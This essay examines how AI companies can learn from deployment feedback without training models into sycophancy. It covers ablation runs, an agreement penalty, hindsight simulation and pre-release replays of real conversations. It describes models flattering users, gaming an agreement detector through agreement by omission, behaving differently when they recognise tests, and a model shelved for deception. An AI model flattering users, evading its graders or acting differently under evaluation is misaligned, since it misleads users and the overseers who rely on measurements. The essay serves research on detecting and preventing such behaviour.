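Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. The version number alone does not show whether it is a corrected GPT-6.1 or a separate model. Zvi described users' first reactions as unpromising but very early, so users can still tell a company something new even after it has shelved one model and tested another.

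### Watching users without training on them

A company could release a model and study how people use it, but keep their ratings, choices and conversations out of training. It would find failures like Bing's much sooner than a laboratory without users would, and it wouldn't teach the model to seek users' approval by rewarding it for getting that approval.

To get the full benefit, the company would also have to keep ratings and return visits out of staff bonuses and out of its launch decisions, where they favoured HH.

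Acting on complaints can also distort a model, because people complain about what annoys them. Suppose a chatbot starts with eight annoying faults and eight pleasant ones, such as exaggerated praise. After each release, users report half of the remaining annoying faults, and the company fixes them. After three releases, one annoying fault and all eight pleasant ones remain. The chatbot has improved, but pleasant faults have risen from half of the total to 89%, and complaints will rarely reveal them. The company therefore has to look for faults itself, by having independent people judge a random sample of conversations or by asking users later how things turned out.

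What the company learns from watching the deployed model will eventually affect training. Staff who see the model give dangerous advice will write a test for it, and later models will train on similar cases. But staff decide what a good answer would have been, whereas a thumbs-up lets the user decide on the spot. Staff can be wrong too, but other people can read their reasons and disagree, which isn't possible with thumbs-up ratings because they come without reasons.

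A company that doesn't train on user feedback loses information about what helps people. Cursor's users accepted a larger share of suggestions after the model learned from their choices, and a programmer's decision to accept a suggestion is reasonably reliable evidence that it was good. A ban on all such training would give up that kind of improvement to prevent flattery, which is a much smaller risk in code completion than in marriage advice.

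SSI may not be able to take this middle course. Sutskever told Patel that he imagines a superintelligence less as a finished expert than as an extremely able and eager 15-year-old who goes out to become a programmer or a doctor and learns by trial and error. Patel extended this to many copies that learn different jobs and pool what they have learned. Each copy would need feedback on its work, and in most jobs that feedback comes from how satisfied a customer or employer is. A laboratory that had trained its model for years without users would then be relying on deployment feedback, and its model would learn from that feedback faster than any current chatbot does.

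## Using feedback from deployment without training in its flaws

To get improvements like Cursor's without the flaws that training on user feedback can create, a company has to choose carefully what to train on, how to test each signal and whose judgement to trust.

### Signals for training and signals for checking

The company should first decide which deployment signals to train the model on and which to use only for measuring it. If it trains on thumbs ratings and the share of thumbs-up rises from 60% to 66%, the answers may be better or merely more pleasing. To find out which, the company needs a measure it did not use in training, such as expert reviews of a random sample of conversations.

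In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people and saw immediate ratings lose their value as a signal in this way. When the chatbot had been trained on judgements made right after the conversation, people's immediate ratings had no detectable relation to how well their purchase met their needs. Immediate ratings did track the quality of the purchase when the chatbot had been trained on judgements made after the outcome was known.

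If a company trains its reward model on 90% of its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and tests it on the other 10%, the test shows whether the model can predict new ratings, but not whether the ratings reward the right behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a similar limit in its tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The test examples came from the same data as the training examples, so the scores don't show how the model would handle new attacks.

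A feedback signal is safer to train on when users can tell whether the answer worked, which is usually possible with code but often not with marriage advice. Return visits are better used for measurement than for training.

The drawback is that the most trustworthy signals are the ones a company would most like to train on. It can train on them if it still has another independent check. A check can also become less reliable without any training, because staff who use expert verdicts to choose among many candidates are selecting for whatever impresses those experts. One remedy is to use one panel of reviewers for everyday decisions and a second panel only before major launches.

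The clearest warning is ratings rising while expert reviewers object, as happened before the April 2025 release. A company can also track how often user ratings and expert reviews agree. If experts approved 85% of the answers that got a thumbs-up last year and approve 70% this year, the ratings have become a worse guide to quality, even if the average rating is still high.

### Four training runs for two signals

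OpenAI reported that each change in its April 2025 update had looked beneficial on its own, so testing new signals one at a time is not enough. Suppose a company wants to test two signals, thumbs ratings and whether the user came back the next day. It needs four training runs that are identical except that one uses neither signal, one uses only the ratings, one uses only the return visits, and one uses both. Each model then answers 2,000 recorded prompts, and reviewers count the flattering answers.

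| Flattering answers (invented) | Without return visits | With return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Without ratings | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| With ratings | 5.0% | 11.0% |

Training on ratings alone raises the flattery rate by 1 percentage point, and training on return visits alone raises it by 0.5. If these effects added up, the model trained on both would flatter 5.5% of the time. It does so 11% of the time, which leaves an interaction of 5.5 points. An engineer who tested only one signal at a time would have seen little to worry about, since chance alone would produce a gap of 1 point or more between two such samples about one time in eight.

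The interaction is about five times its standard error, so the choice of prompts can't explain it. But training is partly random, so two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. If the flattery rate varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, this alone gives the interaction a standard deviation of 2 points, because it combines four runs. The company should therefore repeat some of the runs before acting on a small interaction.

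Removing the ratings from the combined recipe would cut flattery from 11% to 4.5%, and removing the return visits would cut it to 5%. Since either change removes most of the problem, the company can keep whichever signal does more good. If the ratings also improve answers about code and training on return visits only increases return visits, the company should keep the ratings.

The number of runs doubles with each signal, so testing every combination of five signals would take 32 runs. A cheaper design needs seven: one with all five signals, one with none, and five that each leave out a different signal. This shows what the company would gain by removing each signal from the recipe it plans to use, but not which signals interact. Running the tests on a smaller model saves more money, but the full-sized model may behave differently.

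The results also go out of date, because a signal that was harmless may do damage once the training recipe changes. If the released model flatters much more than the matching test run did on the same prompts, something else has changed. One possible cause is training on example answers written by an older model that had learned from ratings.

### A penalty for agreement

If the ratings increase flattery but are too useful to drop, the company can try to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps training from increasing agreement with users' false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, where:

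λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(M_agree / M_correct))

M_agree is the average of e^(β·r) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and M_correct is the same average over its correcting answers. If agreeing always scores one unit more than correcting, M_agree/M_correct is e^β and the penalty is one unit. This cancels the advantage of agreeing, so a model that agreed 20% of the time before training still does so afterwards.

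When scores vary, the right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure. In the earlier example where agreeing answers all scored 1 and one correcting answer in a hundred scored 5, the penalty would be 0.79 at β = 0.5 and 0.09 at β = 1. At β = 2 it would be zero, because training alone would reduce agreement.

The correction gives the policy closest, by KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does. This preserves as much as possible of what the model learned from the reward, though closeness in KL doesn't guarantee that its answers stay equally helpful. The penalty also doesn't reduce any sycophancy already present in the base policy.

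Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty that holds the average rate of agreement steady, though agreement can still increase on some prompts if it falls on others.

The company has to know when the user is wrong, or the penalty will also discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which could be an AI judge, a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity. Agreement is often implicit, as when an answer supports a false belief by leaving out the evidence against it, and training will favour whatever kind of agreement the detector misses.

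Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base policy corrects the user 80% of the time, agrees openly 15% of the time and agrees by omission 5% of the time. Either kind of agreement scores one unit more than a correction, but the detector catches only open agreement, which then loses one unit. One round of training at β = 1 reduces open agreement to 14% but raises agreement by omission to 13%. After seven rounds, open agreement is at 0.3% and agreement by omission is at 98%. Anyone relying on the detector would then think the problem had almost disappeared, while anyone reading the answers would find it in nearly all of them. People should therefore keep reading a sample of answers, and their verdicts should not be used in training.

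Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy when they used the adjusted reward to pick the best of several answers. Choosing among finished answers is easier than training. It remains open whether a model trained with the smallest penalty would keep more of the benefits of feedback than one trained with a cruder penalty.

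### Judging after the outcome

A user who rates an answer immediately has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the answer influences that guess. Liang and colleagues tried to remove this influence with a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The chatbot gives advice, a simulated user acts on it, and a language model simulates what happens next. The evaluator sees the result before judging the conversation. The simulation can exclude the chatbot's claims, so a false promise about a television doesn't improve the simulated television.

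They trained versions of Llama this way to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses, using a larger Llama model as both evaluator and simulator. In the shopping test with people, each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the chatbot. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

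| Result for participants | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Usefulness was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The immediate ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test based on them would not have distinguished between the chatbots, even though one led people to make much worse decisions.

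Shopping suits this method because the advice can be checked against a table of product features, but no such table exists for advice on whether to confront a sister about money. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to distort the outcome, since the chatbot can't influence the simulator's errors. But training can still reward the chatbot for exploiting existing errors. If the simulator wrongly predicts that ultimatums usually work, a chatbot that talks people into ultimatums will score well. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that complicated chains of events would need a more elaborate simulation.

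Surveying real users weeks later avoids the simulator but introduces another bias, because people whom the advice harmed may have left. Suppose 1,000 people follow some advice and it harms 100 of them. If 10% of the harmed users and 40% of the others answer the survey, only 10 of the 370 replies report harm, so a 10% harm rate looks like 2.7%. A company can use follow-up surveys and simulations to check each other. If simulated outcomes are consistently better than reported ones, even though the surveys understate harm, the simulator is too optimistic to supply a reward.

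There is some evidence from real use that first impressions mislead. Anthropic studied conversations that could leave people less able to form accurate beliefs or act on their own values. According to The Decoder, users initially rated the problematic conversations positively.

### Letting someone else judge

A company can also learn from users' conversations without using their approval as a reward. After Anthropic found sycophancy in real conversations about relationships, it built synthetic scenarios from patterns in them, such as users giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each response followed Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.

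In this arrangement, users influence which situations the model trains on, but not which answers are rewarded. The weakness is that the grader may have the same blind spots as the model it grades, and AI graders have rewarded answers that only looked good. If human reviewers disagree with the grader more often as training goes on, the model is probably learning the grader's mistakes.

### Particular users and long conversations

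Once the model is trained, a low average failure rate can still hide a serious problem. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, whose classifier found sycophancy in only 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A company with a target of 10% for the average would have passed this model despite its higher rates on those topics.

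Harm to small groups of users is even easier to miss. If 2% of users are especially easy to manipulate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will contain about 20 of theirs. Even if the chatbot treats a quarter of those users badly, reviewers will see only about five cases, or 0.5% of the sample. Reviewing a few hundred conversations from such users separately would give a much clearer picture, but the company would first have to identify them. Labelling real people as gullible invades their privacy, and a label that reached the model could become a cue that triggers manipulation. Simulated users are safer, though less realistic.

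Long conversations need their own tests. OpenAI introduced tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model says, so each conversation can develop differently. The published score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. Even if 99% of messages comply, about a third of conversations with 40 replies will contain at least one violation, assuming failures are independent. It would help to also report the share of conversations with a failure and whether failures become more common as conversations go on.

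Anthropic tests a new model by giving it part of a real conversation that a user shared through the Feedback button and asking it to continue. Some of these conversations had gone wrong with older Claude models, and the new model reads the earlier answers as its own, which makes it harder to change course. The test measures whether the new model can recover from earlier mistakes, but not how often it would make such mistakes itself.

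Neither test covers everything that can go wrong in a conversation. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that four benchmarks of interaction mostly measured different skills, such as remembering what a user said or repairing a misunderstanding. They recommend that developers publish a profile of results instead of a single score. A profile would reveal a group whose failure rate rises while the average stays flat.

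### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has also started using conversations with one model to predict how the next will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut real ChatGPT conversations off after a randomly chosen user message and have the unreleased model write the next answer. An AI grader checks these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks the model's answers to real users, so OpenAI can measure how accurate its forecasts were.

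The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between models. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a standard test made of difficult prompts.

The replays also look like real use to the model. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests. This matters because models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* says this can mislead policymakers who rely on the results.

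The forecasts were weaker at estimating how common each problem would be. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The researchers forecast that 10.6 answers per 100,000 would encourage harmful emotional reliance, but the real figure was 32.1, about two and a half times the rate for GPT-5.2. Yet before release, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.4 outperformed earlier models in all its simulated mental health conversations. The results are not directly comparable, because the simulated users were designed to be difficult, but they show why a company needs to keep measuring after release.

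The largest errors were due in good part to differences between the test system and the live product, such as how tools worked. Engineers may be able to fix these differences, but other limits are harder to remove. Each replay produces a single answer, so it can't show how a user and a new model would influence each other over weeks. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear among a million replays. The 20 tracked categories include reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional reliance, but not sycophancy.

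Replays would be especially useful when combined with ablation runs. A company could give the same recorded conversations to models trained with and without users' ratings and grade both sets of answers for sycophancy. This would show what the ratings had changed in realistic situations without exposing anyone to either model. The company would have to keep those conversations out of training, or the test would no longer be independent of the training data.

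### Promises and outside checks

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. Before then, it had mostly used its hallucination and deception tests to track progress. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

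In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. That decision fits the promise, but the company still decides how serious an objection is. The system card for GPT-5.4 describes the replays as a pilot and a check for regressions. A substantial deterioration would have led OpenAI to investigate further, which is weaker than a rule that blocks the launch. To make the promise easier to verify, a company could record its reviewers' verdicts before they see any A/B results and publish its reasons whenever it overrules them. Repeated launches over reviewers' objections would show that the promise no longer constrained the company.

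Outsiders have checked little of this. OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models and mostly use their own models as graders. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues went further than most by publicly registering their forecasts before looking at the results. However, they all work at OpenAI, they revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, and they corrected errors after seeing the outcomes.

They also tested a method that outsiders could use, which replays conversations from WildChat, a public collection that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5 models, WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. That is enough to detect a large change, but an outside auditor would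 need newer public conversations and a grader for sycophancy to check whether a company's use of feedback was making its chatbot flatter people.
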